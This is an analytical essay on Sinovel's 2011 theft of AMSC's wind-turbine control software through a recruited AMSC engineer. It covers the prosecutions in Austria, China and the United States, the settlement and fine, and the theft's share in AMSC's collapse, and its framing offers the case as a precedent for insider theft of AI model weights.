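# Sinovel's theft of AMSC's wind-turbine software and its use as a precedent for the theft of AI technology

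## What AMSC supplied and how its software was taken

AMSC, a Massachusetts company then called American Superconductor, supplied the electronics and software that controlled wind turbines made by Sinovel Wind Group, a Chinese company. In 2011 Sinovel obtained the control software by recruiting an AMSC engineer, Dejan Karabasevic, to copy it. In January 2018 a federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. By then AMSC had lost most of its market value and over half its staff. The theft is unusually well documented because investigators collected messages, contracts and log files. It is therefore a useful comparison for the possible theft of AI developers' code and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves), which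 an employee could also copy.

### The two companies

*China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012), a Bloomberg report, gives the fullest account of how the theft came to light. According to the report, four MIT professors founded AMSC in 1987 to make power lines out of superconductors, and the business lost money for decades. In 2006 AMSC hired Daniel McGahn, later its chief executive, who steered it towards wind power and China. The company also bought Windtec, a small firm in Klagenfurt, Austria, that designed control systems for turbines.

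Sinovel's founder, Han Junliang, had spent 17 years at the state-owned Dalian Heavy Industry Group, which became one of Sinovel's major shareholders. AMSC (2013) dates the partnership between AMSC and Sinovel from 2005, shortly after Sinovel's founding, while other accounts date it from 2006. By 2011 Sinovel was the world's second-largest wind-turbine maker, building thousands of turbines a year.

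Sinovel made the turbines, and AMSC sold it engineering services and control electronics. These included a power converter, which conditions the electricity before it reaches the grid, and a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that adjusts settings such as blade pitch. A 1.5-megawatt turbine could contain up to $200,000 worth of electronics.

By 2011 too many Chinese manufacturers were competing for too few orders, and the price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine had dropped by about 40 percent, while multiyear contracts kept AMSC's prices fixed. Louis Schwartz, a consultant on the Chinese wind industry, told Riley and Vance that AMSC's products had risen from about 12 percent of a Sinovel turbine's cost in 2008 to 18 percent in 2011. In March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracted to buy more than $700 million of further goods and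 services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's June 2013 press release on the indictment, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft of Amsc Trade Secrets*. Prosecutors argued that Sinovel stole the software to avoid both obligations.

### Why the grid rules made the software valuable

Low-voltage ride-through (LVRT) is a wind turbine's ability to stay connected to the power grid when the voltage briefly drops, as it can when a tree falls on a transmission line. A turbine with basic controls disconnects to protect itself. Losing one turbine hardly matters, but the drop affects every turbine on a wind farm, and if they all disconnect at once, the already strained grid loses a power station's worth of electricity.

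Thousands of Chinese turbines lacked low-voltage ride-through (LVRT). In April 2011, 1,346 of them shut down suddenly and disrupted the grid in two provinces, a failure that LVRT would have prevented, Riley and Vance wrote. Chinese regulators had proposed rules that would force owners to retrofit existing turbines. Sinovel would need new software for thousands of installed turbines, and AMSC was the obvious seller because its electronics ran all of Sinovel's 1.5-megawatt turbines. AMSC regarded the coming rule as its only leverage over a customer that had stopped paying.

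### Why a customer with the software still needed the source code

Programmers write software as source code, which other engineers can read and change. A compiler translates it into compiled code, which runs on the device. The translation discards most of the names and notes that show what each part is for, so compiled code is hard to read or alter. AMSC also encrypted the software in the systems it sold to Sinovel.

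A turbine maker in that position can run the program it has bought but cannot readily add a function such as LVRT, remove a time limit, or make the program work with another company's converter. Sinovel had reason to want all three changes. In September 2011, McGahn suggested in Greentech Media's *American Superconductor Files Suit Against China Wind Giant Sinovel* that Sinovel might be altering the code so that it could use electronics from Guotong, a company it had helped to found, in its turbines. Two months earlier, AMSC's investigators had opened a Sinovel turbine and found a Guotong converter, nearly identical to AMSC's, in place of the original.

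McGahn also said that the investigation had shown AMSC's encryption to be effective, so that "outright theft was necessary". This somewhat overstates how well the encryption worked. The turbine with the Guotong converter was running an older version of AMSC's control software, which Sinovel had obtained in 2010 and which, Riley and Vance reported, Sinovel's own engineers had decrypted. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent who handled the case, gave a consistent account in a first-person article for the trade publication Recharge. He wrote that AMSC's engineers inspected a turbine in the Gobi Desert in 2010 and suspected that Sinovel had hacked the control software. AMSC responded by adding encryption and a time limit, meant to keep Sinovel paying for its licence. So Sinovel could apparently already copy an old version without inside help, but to keep its fleet up to date it turned to an insider whose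 job gave him legitimate access to what it wanted.

### The recruitment of Dejan Karabasevic

Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation engineering department at AMSC Windtec in Klagenfurt. He had been travelling to China since 2006 and had developed close ties with Sinovel's staff, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. Mayers wrote that Karabasevic ate and slept alongside Sinovel's engineers at remote wind farms, and that Han identified him early as someone whose loyalty could be bought. Mayers had spent years investigating Karabasevic, which may have affected his remarks on the engineer's ego and appetites.

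There is better evidence for the grievance itself. North American Wind Power's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage* reported from Austria in 2011 that Karabasevic's lawyer said his client was unhappy about a change in his responsibilities. Prosecutors in Wisconsin later showed the jury Skype messages from the months before Karabasevic quit. In one, quoted in an NPR report carried by GBH, he wrote that he felt "like a loser" and that the people laughing at him would stop once he left.

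Su Liying, Sinovel's deputy director of research and development, and Zhao Haichun, a technology manager there, began recruiting Karabasevic in 2010. That December he sent Sinovel his AMSC employment contract to review, and by January 2011 Sinovel was looking for an apartment for him in Beijing.

Press accounts put the job offer to Karabasevic at $1.7 million over six years, or a little over $280,000 a year. The indictment described the pay as about double what he earned at AMSC. Han signed the contract. *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil*, patent attorney Eric Lane's summary of the indictment in CleanTechies, adds that the paperwork made it appear that Karabasevic would work for a time at a different company, a maker of turbine blades, a cover that an ordinary hire would probably not need.

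Karabasevic received very little of this money. Erin Ailworth reported in The Boston Globe in September 2011 that he had told the Austrian authorities he received nearly $20,700 between January and June of that year. This is evidently the 15,000 euros reported in the Austrian trade press. PiMagazine Asia reported that Sinovel never gave him the promised job.

### The download, and when he resigned

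According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, prosecutors proved at trial that Karabasevic secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to a computer in Klagenfurt on 7 March 2011. The code ran the PM3000, a power module in AMSC's electrical control system, and AMSC kept the code at its office in Middleton. Mayers writes that Karabasevic took the program from the Wisconsin server while in a Sinovel apartment in Beijing. The Justice Department's version is safer to rely on, because Karabasevic did work on the code in Beijing two months later and Mayers may have combined the two events.

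Sinovel probably obtained more than the PM3000 code. Lane's summary of the indictment also lists the source code for the programmable logic controller. In Austria, Karabasevic admitted to downloading the latest version of AMSC's "C12" turbine software and copying parts of it into the version that Sinovel already had. AMSC said that 15 programmers had spent five years on the software. In 2011, before the FBI had finished its work, McGahn described the loss as source code for the 1.5-megawatt turbines and compiled code for the power module. The jury later convicted Sinovel on the charge that the power module's source code was taken too.

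Retellings often blur the date of his resignation, which matters for judging what AMSC did wrong. Winant (2018) reports in *Sinovel Wind Group found guilty of IP theft valued at $800 million*, which draws on the indictment, that the employee resigned in March 2011, kept access to Windtec's computer network into May, and formally left on 30 June. Winant wrongly reports that the Wisconsin jury convicted the three individuals as well as the company. But the employee's lawyer and the Austrian trial coverage also put the resignation in March, and Riley and Vance place it at the end of that month.

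If that is right, Karabasevic was still an employee in good standing when he took the PM3000 code, and cutting off his access on the day he gave notice would have been about three weeks too late to stop him. It might have stopped his later downloads, though. AMSC already knew he was leaving by April, when, according to the spokesman for the Klagenfurt prosecutor, he gathered much of his data by plugging external hard drives into his work laptop and downloading from a company network.

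Sinovel had meanwhile broken with its supplier. On 31 March it turned away a shipment of AMSC components worth $70 million.

### Turning the code into a product

The stolen code needed changes before Sinovel could use it. The company gave Karabasevic a laptop for this, and by his own confession he spent five days from 10 May adapting the software in his Beijing apartment, then travelled to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it on working turbines. Su complained of error messages when she tested the software, and Karabasevic modified the code to remove them, according to Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets*. He emailed the modified software to one of the Sinovel employees. A turbine then passed Sinovel's "voltage sag" test, which checks whether it stays connected when the voltage dips. One of the Sinovel employees told him on Skype that the success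 was "all because of you".

So Sinovel obtained the engineer's labour as well as the files. Its research department could test the code and report faults, but when the program failed, it went back to the engineer, who had run the department that wrote such software. It is unclear how far Sinovel could have got with the files alone, but the exchange with Su suggests that it would at least have made slower progress.

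AMSC claimed in a Beijing court filing that the stolen code was in more than 1,000 Sinovel turbines by July 2011, but McGahn spoke publicly in September of "hundreds".

### The turbine that would not stop

AMSC had been using one of Sinovel's turbines in the Gobi Desert to test a new version of its control software, programmed to disable the turbine when the test period ended. In June 2011, several weeks after the period ended, the blades were still turning. Three AMSC technicians climbed the tower but could not find the fault, and they sent a copy of the software to Klagenfurt.

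The engineers there found a near-perfect replica of AMSC's own program in which, Ailworth reported, only an identification number was off. A Windtec programmer later told the Austrian court that it was a version AMSC had never sold to Sinovel. The engineers also concluded that Sinovel must have had full access to the source code. McGahn heard their report by phone in St. Petersburg on 15 June. The programmed shutdown that gave Sinovel away looks very like the time limit that Mayers says AMSC introduced after the suspected hack of 2010. If they were the same measure, AMSC's precaution failed to prevent the copying and then exposed it. (Some later accounts date the discovery itself to late 2010, perhaps by confusing the two inspections.)

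Investigators took about two weeks to find the culprit. Few employees had the codes to get past AMSC's encryption, which soon narrowed the suspects to three, all in Klagenfurt. Log files showed that someone had loaded the altered software onto the turbine on 2 June and again on 10 June, and two of the suspects had not been in China on those days. The third, Karabasevic, was using up his leave but still had his company email account, which he had been opening from computers in China whose network addresses matched Sinovel's offices and wind farms.

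Forensic specialists then recovered data he had tried to wipe from his company laptop, including hundreds of messages with three Sinovel employees and an email with the source code attached. Austrian police arrested him in Klagenfurt on 1 July, and he confessed. Investigators found the $1.7 million contract in a locked closet in the Beijing apartment. The FBI later used search warrants to obtain a larger set of messages from his Yahoo and Gmail accounts.

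The evidence that most helped American prosecutors bring the case came from turbines Sinovel exported to the United States. In 2011 and 2012 Sinovel commissioned turbines in the Massachusetts towns of Charlestown, Fairhaven and Scituate, the nearest less than 40 miles from AMSC's headquarters. FBI agents examined four of the turbines in 2012 and found modified versions of AMSC's software, according to *Trial Over Theft of Wind Technology Spotlights U.S.-China Tensions* (Ailworth, 2018). Sinovel had compiled that software from the stolen source code. The American companies that built the turbines helped the investigation, and nobody accused them of wrongdoing.

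### Sinovel's answer, and AMSC's lapses

Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case* reports that Sinovel denied all the allegations, saying that AMSC's products did not meet Chinese grid requirements and that it had developed LVRT itself. The complaint about AMSC's products could be true whether or not Sinovel stole anything. The claim of independent development is much harder to believe, given a confession, a contract with the chairman's signature, and AMSC's code inside turbines that AMSC had not programmed. At trial, Sinovel's lawyer instead told the jury that Karabasevic had downloaded the code alone and for himself, according to CGTN's *Trial involving Chinese wind energy firm Sinovel begins in US*.

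Sinovel also argued in court that AMSC had protected its source code poorly. The jury convicted Sinovel, but the argument has some merit as a criticism of AMSC's security. AMSC did take the risk of theft by a Chinese partner seriously. McGahn interviewed 400 people to fill the first 30 jobs in China, had the sensitive components built in the United States, and kept the turbine-control source code in Klagenfurt on a server with no internet connection. Access required a password, and employees had to certify that they accepted the confidentiality rules.

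Nearly all of these protections guarded against outsiders or staff in China, but the person who took the code was a department head in Austria with his own password. He was able to secretly download source code from across the Atlantic and to copy files to external drives after giving notice. Windtec had reasons to keep him connected, because he was one of its most valuable programmers and had agreed with his bosses to stay in touch while they looked for a replacement. The commentary site IPWatchdog advises companies to weigh the risk of continued access before keeping on employees who have resigned. That advice fits the copying in April better than the download of 7 March. Software that flags unusual transfers, which Winant recommends, might have caught both. More than three months passed between the download and the phone call to St. Petersburg.

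## What the courts decided and what the conviction cost Sinovel

The June 2011 discovery of the theft led to proceedings in three countries. Austria prosecuted Karabasevic, AMSC sued Sinovel in China, and the United States charged Sinovel, two of its managers and Karabasevic in Wisconsin. Only the American case ended in a judgment against Sinovel, which was convicted of theft, not of spying for a government.

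### The two federal crimes

Since 1996, US law has had two separate crimes for stealing trade secrets. To prove theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832), prosecutors must show that the thief took a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that this would injure the owner (Congressional Research Service 2014). To prove economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831), they do not have to prove injury to the owner, but they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Economic espionage carries heavier penalties, with up to 15 years in prison for an individual, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets. In 2011 the maximum fine for a company was $10 million for economic espionage and $5 million for theft of trade secrets.

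The Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets, conspiring to steal them, and wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communications). Prosecutors did not charge Sinovel with economic espionage, so the jury did not have to decide whether Chinese officials ordered the theft, knew about it or stood to gain from it.

### Sinovel's ties to the Chinese state

Sinovel had such ties. A state-owned group was a major shareholder, and Sinovel's own lawyers put the Chinese government's stake at 18 percent when they asked a US appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, for special consideration. In *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb* (2015), the judges answered that US law gives a company a sovereign's protections only if a foreign state owns a majority of it.

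That test concerns immunity, though. The espionage statute covers any company that a foreign government "substantially" owns, controls or sponsors, so a minority stake would not have ruled out the charge. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that the thieves meant to help the government or knew the theft would, and the motive they presented was purely commercial.

The best evidence of state involvement comes from a hack of AMSC during the lawsuits, not from the theft itself. While AMSC was suing Sinovel in China, 13 people at AMSC received an email that seemed to come from a board member, with an attached article called "A Harsh Winter for Sinovel and China's Wind Industry". A few of them opened it, and malicious code gave the sender access to the company's network. AMSC hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate. CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said in CBS News'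 *The Great Brain Robbery* (2016) that the firm had determined "with great confidence" that the intruders were from Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. CrowdStrike inferred from the list of recipients that the intruders wanted AMSC's legal strategy as well as its code.

The broadcast did not present the technical evidence pointing to the unit, and CrowdStrike was working for AMSC. Asked for comment, the Chinese government complained of "groundless speculation". The attribution is plausible, because in 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the same unit with economic espionage against other American organisations. But even if correct, it shows only that the state took an interest in the dispute after AMSC sued, not that the state was involved in recruiting Karabasevic.

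### Karabasevic's conviction in Austria

Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Klagenfurt on 23 September 2011, less than three months after his arrest. North American Wind Power reported that the offences were fraudulent data handling and distribution of trade secrets, and that he had cooperated with the authorities to get a lighter sentence. AMSC's filings describe one of the charges as "economic espionage", but this was an Austrian charge, not the American crime of that name.

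Reports of Karabasevic's sentence disagree. North American Wind Power reports 12 months in jail, two years of probation and 200,000 euros in damages, while Power Magazine reports three years in prison and $270,000. These are probably the same sentence, a three-year term with two years suspended, and the same sum in two currencies. Vindobona's *Windtec* (2012) also reports one year's imprisonment. In a podcast from the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection (2021), Mayers, the FBI agent, recalled a nine-month sentence during which Karabasevic went out to work by day and returned to custody at night. He blamed weak Austrian law for the light sentence. Even by the harsher accounts, no one is known to have served more than about a year in prison for the theft.

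### AMSC's claims in China

In September 2011 AMSC began an arbitration and three lawsuits in China, claiming a total of nearly $1.2 billion at the exchange rates used in its 2017 annual report. The report shows that the claims had achieved little by then.

| Claim | What AMSC sought | Position in May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration over the supply contracts, Beijing | $70 million for past shipments, and performance of contracts worth $667 million | Still in "early technical review" |
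| Trade secret infringement, Beijing | $421 million | No decision |
| Copyright infringement by Sinovel, Beijing | $6 million | Dismissed in 2015 for lack of evidence; appeal undecided |
| Copyright infringement involving Guotong's converters, Hainan | $0.2 million | Dismissed in 2015 for lack of evidence; first appeal failed in 2016 |

Sinovel filed a counterclaim in the arbitration in October 2011, arguing that AMSC's goods did not meet the standards in the contracts. It first asked for about $54 million and by December had raised this to $174 million. In February 2012 it filed a further claim for $15 million. It also told the press that it had repeatedly asked AMSC to improve its inverters.

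Sinovel was still making this argument when the American trial began. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes a stock exchange filing of January 2018, in which Sinovel said it had asked to end the contract in October 2011 because of the quality of AMSC's products. But by October 2011, Sinovel had been refusing deliveries for six months, Karabasevic had confessed and AMSC had sued. Some of the complaints may have been genuine, but the parties settled before the arbitrators ruled on them.

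Nearly six years of litigation in China had won AMSC nothing. The dismissals for lack of evidence are hard to reconcile with a confession in Austria and with what the American jury later accepted. The courts may have favoured a large domestic company. AMSC may also have been unable to prove enough on its own, since CBS News reported that the Chinese authorities refused to investigate, whereas the American prosecutors could use evidence from the FBI's searches. AMSC's summary of the rulings includes too little of the courts' reasoning to assess these explanations.

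### Serving a Chinese company through its subsidiary

A federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Sinovel, Su Liying, Zhao Haichun and Karabasevic in June 2013. Before the case against Sinovel could proceed, prosecutors had to serve the company with a summons. China was unlikely to help, because its judicial assistance agreement with the United States did not oblige it to deliver a document that required someone to appear as the accused.

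So the prosecutors served Sinovel's wholly owned American subsidiary instead, through its registered agents in Delaware and Texas and by courier to its Houston office. In August 2013 Sinovel's lawyers came to court solely to argue that this did not count as serving Sinovel. A magistrate judge and the district judge, Barbara Crabb, both disagreed. They held that the subsidiary was Sinovel's "alter ego" under Delaware law, meaning it had so little independence that serving it amounted to serving its parent.

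Sinovel appealed, arguing among other things that a trial would damage relations between the United States and China. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in July 2015 because defendants must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. It also declined to issue a writ of mandamus, an order to a lower court that appeals courts reserve for extraordinary cases. The judges noted that the Justice Department, not the courts, was responsible for weighing the diplomatic harm of a prosecution.

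The Seventh Circuit never decided whether prosecutors had served Sinovel properly, though Mayers recalled its decision as a ruling that they had. Kinnaird, O'Brien and colleagues, lawyers in private practice, pointed out that the decision left foreign companies with no appellate guidance on when serving a subsidiary is enough. The dispute had taken two years, and it might have taken much longer if Sinovel had not opened an American office. The law firm Orrick had warned in 2013 that foreign defendants were using the rules on service to stall prosecutions indefinitely. A change to the federal rules in December 2016 closed much of this gap by letting prosecutors serve organisations outside the United States.

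### The trial, and the people who never faced one

The 11-day trial took place in Madison in January 2018. The engineers who wrote the software testified, as did Austrian colleagues who had worked closely with Karabasevic. Mayers recalled that prosecutors brought in a power module weighing five or six hundred pounds to show the jury what the software ran on. They had compared the software from the Massachusetts turbines with AMSC's licensed version, with what Karabasevic took, and with the changes he made in Beijing. On 24 January the jury convicted Sinovel on all three counts.

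Sinovel was the only defendant on trial. Su and Zhao lived in China, and Karabasevic had moved to Serbia. The Seventh Circuit noted in 2015 that prosecutors had not served any of them and did not expect them to appear. None of the three has been convicted in the Wisconsin case, although some accounts suggest otherwise. Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Austria. The indictment did not name Han Junliang, the chairman who had signed Karabasevic's contract.

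### The settlement

AMSC and Sinovel settled on 3 July 2018, three days before the sentencing. AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) contains the full agreement. Sinovel agreed to pay $32.5 million at once and $25 million within ten months of the sentencing, for a total of $57.5 million. The court adopted the same $57.5 million as restitution, so AMSC was not paid twice. A former Sinovel chairman personally guaranteed the second instalment. AMSC (2018) reported receiving it in December, more than four months early.

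The terms were quite generous to Sinovel. The agreement describes both instalments as "overdue payment", as if Sinovel were settling an old bill. AMSC withdrew its Chinese cases and agreed to ask the Justice Department to consider dropping the charges against Su and Zhao. It also granted Sinovel a licence, at no extra charge, to use and modify the control software for its 1.5-megawatt turbines. The licensed versions included C12 1.4.3, which, according to Greentech Media, Karabasevic had upgraded for Sinovel. For the PM3000 power module, the licence covered only compiled code, not the source code at the centre of the trial.

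AMSC had reasons to accept $57.5 million, even though it was claiming more than that in arbitration for past shipments alone. Its Chinese cases were going badly, and BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* reported that restitution from Sinovel had looked difficult to collect. The timing suggests that the criminal case made Sinovel pay. Sinovel settled less than six months after the verdict, and the agreement required AMSC to tell the judge about the first payment on the day it arrived.

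### Why the fine was so small

On 6 July Judge James Peterson fined Sinovel $1.5 million and put it on probation for up to a year, until it had paid the restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice called this "the maximum statutory fine" in *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Observers had expected far more. At the indictment, the department had said that Sinovel faced a fine on each count of up to twice the alleged loss of $800 million, which would total $4.8 billion for the three counts. Foley, in *China's corporate spying*, noted that this exceeded the company's total assets of $4.6 billion. A month after the verdict, Duane Morris, in *Three Lessons from the Conviction of Sinovel Wind Group*, still thought that the fines could exceed $1 billion.

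These forecasts relied on a general rule in federal law that caps a fine at the standard amount for the offence or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, so the rule would have allowed a fine of over $1 billion. The Justice Department did not explain why the court could not impose a fine that large.

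The most likely reason the fine was only $1.5 million is *Southern Union v. United States*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision that held that a jury, not a judge, must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. The Justice Department attributes the $550 million loss figure to the court, and its account of the verdict mentions no jury finding on the size of the loss. Without such a finding, the general maximum for a company is $500,000 per felony, or exactly $1.5 million for three. However, the trade secrets statute had its own corporate maximum of $5 million in 2011, so the theft count alone would seem to have allowed a larger fine.

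Congress raised that limit in 2016, too late for a theft in 2011. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a company convicted of theft of trade secrets can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. The higher limit might not have produced an enormous fine anyway. In 2011, AMSC valued the stolen software at 7.5 million euros, based on what it took to write, and three times that is 22.5 million euros. Prosecutors could argue for a higher value by counting the turbines that the software allowed Sinovel to sell or upgrade.

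### Whether the penalty could deter

The fine and the compensation for victims total $59.85 million: a $1.5 million fine, $57.5 million for AMSC, and $850,000 for other victims, whom Orrick identifies as Massachusetts turbine operators. The total is about 7.5 percent of the $800 million that Sinovel owed or had promised to AMSC.

The other 92.5 percent was not all profit for Sinovel, because about $700 million of the total was for goods and services that AMSC had yet to supply. Sinovel avoided paying for these but had to do without them and find other converters for its turbines. Its gain would be whatever it saved on replacement parts and software development, plus its earnings from turbines that it could not otherwise have sold or upgraded, minus its legal costs and any business it lost. Those figures are not public.

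The penalty is better compared with Sinovel's existing debt to AMSC, which was more than $100 million. Sinovel ended up paying AMSC $57.5 million, more than seven years after the theft. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the full $59.85 million was worth only about $34 million at the time of the theft. So Sinovel would probably have paid more by settling its bill on time, at least before its legal costs, unless AMSC's goods were as poor as it claimed. Sinovel also had the software in the meantime. In January 2016, two and a half years after the indictment, McGahn told CBS News that a turbine with the stolen code was still running in Massachusetts.

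The people involved do not seem to have expected serious consequences. Mayers said they saw no risk in what they were doing, and recalled Han comparing the software to cabbage. The indictment did not alarm investors much either. Sinovel's shares fell 5.5 percent on 28 June 2013, a small drop for a company facing a possible fine larger than its assets. Foley argued at the time that large fines and arrests are hard to enforce across borders, which can make the consequences of getting caught seem acceptable.

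The prosecution had consequences beyond the fine. Sinovel hired two large American law firms and fought the case for years. Su and Zhao risked arrest if they travelled to the United States or to a country willing to extradite them. The effect on exports may have mattered more, since Sinovel wanted to sell turbines around the world and FBI agents had climbed the towers of its few American customers. It is unclear how many foreign orders Sinovel lost as a result. By mid-2013, China's securities regulator was also investigating the company for possible accounting violations, and the Chinese turbine market was still glutted.

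US tariffs of 25 percent on $34 billion of Chinese goods took effect the day Sinovel was sentenced, and Orrick noted that the Trump administration had used thefts of this kind to justify them. But tariffs apply to honest exporters as well as thieves, so they give a single company little reason to behave better. A criminal case targets the company responsible, but it works only if that company has something within reach of an American court. Sinovel had a subsidiary in Houston and four turbines in Massachusetts, but a company that used stolen software only in China would have had much less to fear.

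## How much of AMSC's collapse came from the theft

Prosecutors blamed the theft for AMSC's collapse in 2011. The direct cause was the loss of Sinovel's business. AMSC would probably have lost some of that business even without the theft, because Sinovel was already paying late and said it had too many parts in stock. The stolen code probably helped turn a slump in Sinovel's orders into a complete and permanent end to them.

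### What the loss figures measure

Accounts of the case often run four figures together.

| Figure | What it measures | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | Fall in the market value of AMSC's shares | Shareholders |
| Over $800 million | Sinovel's unpaid bills plus its contracted future purchases | AMSC, less the costs it no longer had to meet |
| Over $550 million | AMSC's losses from the theft, as found by the judge at sentencing | AMSC |
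| Almost 700 | Jobs lost at AMSC | Employees |

Adding the three dollar figures would count the same loss several times. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so much of the fall in AMSC's shares reflected investors' estimate of what the Sinovel contracts had been worth. The job losses resulted from the lost business and saved AMSC money; the company expected the first round of cuts to save about $30 million a year.

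The $1 billion figure also depends on the dates chosen, which the U.S. Department of Justice did not give. AMSC had about 51 million shares outstanding, so the fall in its share price from nearly $25 just before the bad news to around $7 in September 2011 reduced its market value by about $900 million. The fall from the late 2010 peak to the June 2011 low reduced it by about $1.6 billion.

The $800 million is mostly future sales, which AMSC would have had to spend money to fulfil. According to American Superconductor's *Form 10-K* (2011), its annual report for the year to March 2011, the company's order book was $921.5 million with Sinovel and $228.4 million without, so Sinovel's orders came to about $693 million. At the previous year's gross margin of 36 percent, those orders would have brought in about $250 million after production costs. AMSC also had $62 million in unpaid Sinovel bills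 and wrote off about $100 million on surplus stock and commitments to buy parts, mostly because of Sinovel. These three amounts total a little over $400 million, well below the judge's figure. BloombergQuint reported the judge's finding without explaining how he reached it.

The $62 million, which excludes value added tax, is also much less than the "more than $100 million" that prosecutors said Sinovel owed. The prosecutors' figure may include the $65.2 million of goods that Sinovel refused on 31 March. If $62 million is right, the 2018 settlement nearly covered the original debt, before interest.

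AMSC's job losses were spread over years. The company had 848 employees at the end of March 2011 and 599 five months later. GBH reported that the workforce eventually fell from nearly 1,000 to fewer than 300. That drop fits the official figure, but GBH's starting number is higher than the one in the annual report. The later cuts are harder to attribute to events in 2011.

### The argument that the theft caused the collapse

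With the source code, Sinovel could add low-voltage ride-through (LVRT) to its 1.5-megawatt turbines, and potentially switch to other companies' converters, without AMSC's help. It could then refuse AMSC's deliveries and keep building turbines, which would reduce AMSC's revenue and share price. Timothy O'Shea, one of the prosecutors, told NPR that AMSC supplied "sort of the brains of the turbines", and that Sinovel could build the turbines more cheaply if it did that part itself.

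The last step of the argument is well supported. Sinovel provided 67, 70 and 68 percent of AMSC's revenue in the three years to March 2011, and no other customer provided more than 10 percent. Some reports put Sinovel's share at three-quarters, a figure that probably comes from AMSC's uncorrected accounts for the nine months to December 2010.

AMSC's corrected accounts imply revenue of about $60 million in the first three months of 2011. NPR's figure for that quarter, more than $100 million, is too high and resembles what AMSC had originally reported for the previous quarter. NPR reported that revenue fell to $9 million in the next three months. Customers other than Sinovel had been providing about $23 million a quarter, so revenue from them must have dropped sharply too. Part of that drop may have come from stricter accounting for other Chinese customers that were slow to pay.

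The claim that Sinovel refused AMSC's deliveries because it had the code is weaker. In a 2013 article, *Criminal Charges Mark New Phase*, the Center for American Progress argued that Sinovel turned away AMSC's goods as soon as it had the technology. But when Sinovel refused the deliveries on 31 March, it had at most an unfinished product. Karabasevic did not adapt the software until May, and the altered version was running on the Gobi turbine in June. If the theft explains the refusal, Sinovel must have expected the code to work, which is plausible because it had already hired the engineer who could make it work.

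### The share price fell before the theft was known

AMSC (2011) announced on 5 April that Sinovel had refused deliveries, and said it believed Sinovel wanted to reduce its stock before accepting more. The announcement did not mention theft, which AMSC did not discover until June. AMSC also cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $430 million to less than $355 million. The next day its shares were down $9.73, or 39 percent, at $15.15, according to a market report reposted in Climateer Investing's *American Superconductor* (2011), and they fell further during the day.

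| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October to December 2010 | AMSC records revenue from Sinovel shipments that it later decides it should not have counted before payment |
| November 2010 | AMSC sells 4.6 million new shares at $35.50 each |
| Early March 2011 | Sinovel makes its last payment; Karabasevic downloads the code on 7 March |
| 31 March | Sinovel refuses parts worth about $65.2 million |
| 5 April | AMSC announces the refusal |
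| 6 April | AMSC's shares fall by about 40 percent |
| 15 June | McGahn learns that a Sinovel turbine is running copied software |
| By 30 June | AMSC's shares have traded as low as $7.40 |
| August | AMSC starts a restructuring that cuts jobs worldwide |
| September | AMSC publicly accuses Sinovel and reports a net loss of $186.3 million for the year to March |

AMSC's shares had already fallen from more than $24 to around $7 when it accused Sinovel in September, Worcester Business Journal's *AMSC Files Charges Vs. Chinese Customer* reported. So investors were reacting to the loss of a customer rather than to the theft. The theft could still have caused the fall if Sinovel refused the deliveries because it had the code. But anyone who attributes the fall to the theft has to show that the theft caused the refusal.

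### The other causes

AMSC's dependence on Sinovel explains why the damage was so large. In August 2011, before the accusation, the investment analyst Carter Driscoll told the Worcester Business Journal (*Tech Firm Hits On Hard Times*, 2011) that Sinovel's conduct was "really slimy" but that AMSC "could have known better" than to rely on one customer. Another analyst, Jeremy Hellman, said that AMSC was winning other business but that Sinovel kept ordering more. AMSC had agreed to buy The Switch, a Finnish converter maker, partly to reduce this dependence. But The Switch got 87 percent of its revenue from Goldwind, another Chinese turbine maker, so the purchase would have left AMSC heavily exposed to the same market.

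Sinovel's late payments began before the download. Some of the bills outstanding on 31 March 2011 were more than six months old, so they dated from before October 2010. Sinovel began recruiting Karabasevic sometime in 2010, so it may already have been planning to do without AMSC, but a cash shortage is a simpler explanation. International Business Times' *AMSC warns of Q4 loss as top customer refuses shipments* attributed Sinovel's refusal of shipments to a slowdown in the Chinese wind market. Sinovel's finances were also worse than they looked. Caixin's *Wind Giant Sinovel Pays Aggrieved Investors $363,000* (Han, 2018) reports that China's securities regulator later found that the company had inflated its 2011 earnings by 38 percent.

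But a glut does not explain why Sinovel never resumed buying from AMSC. A company still making turbines eventually uses up its parts and has to buy more, from its old supplier or a new one.

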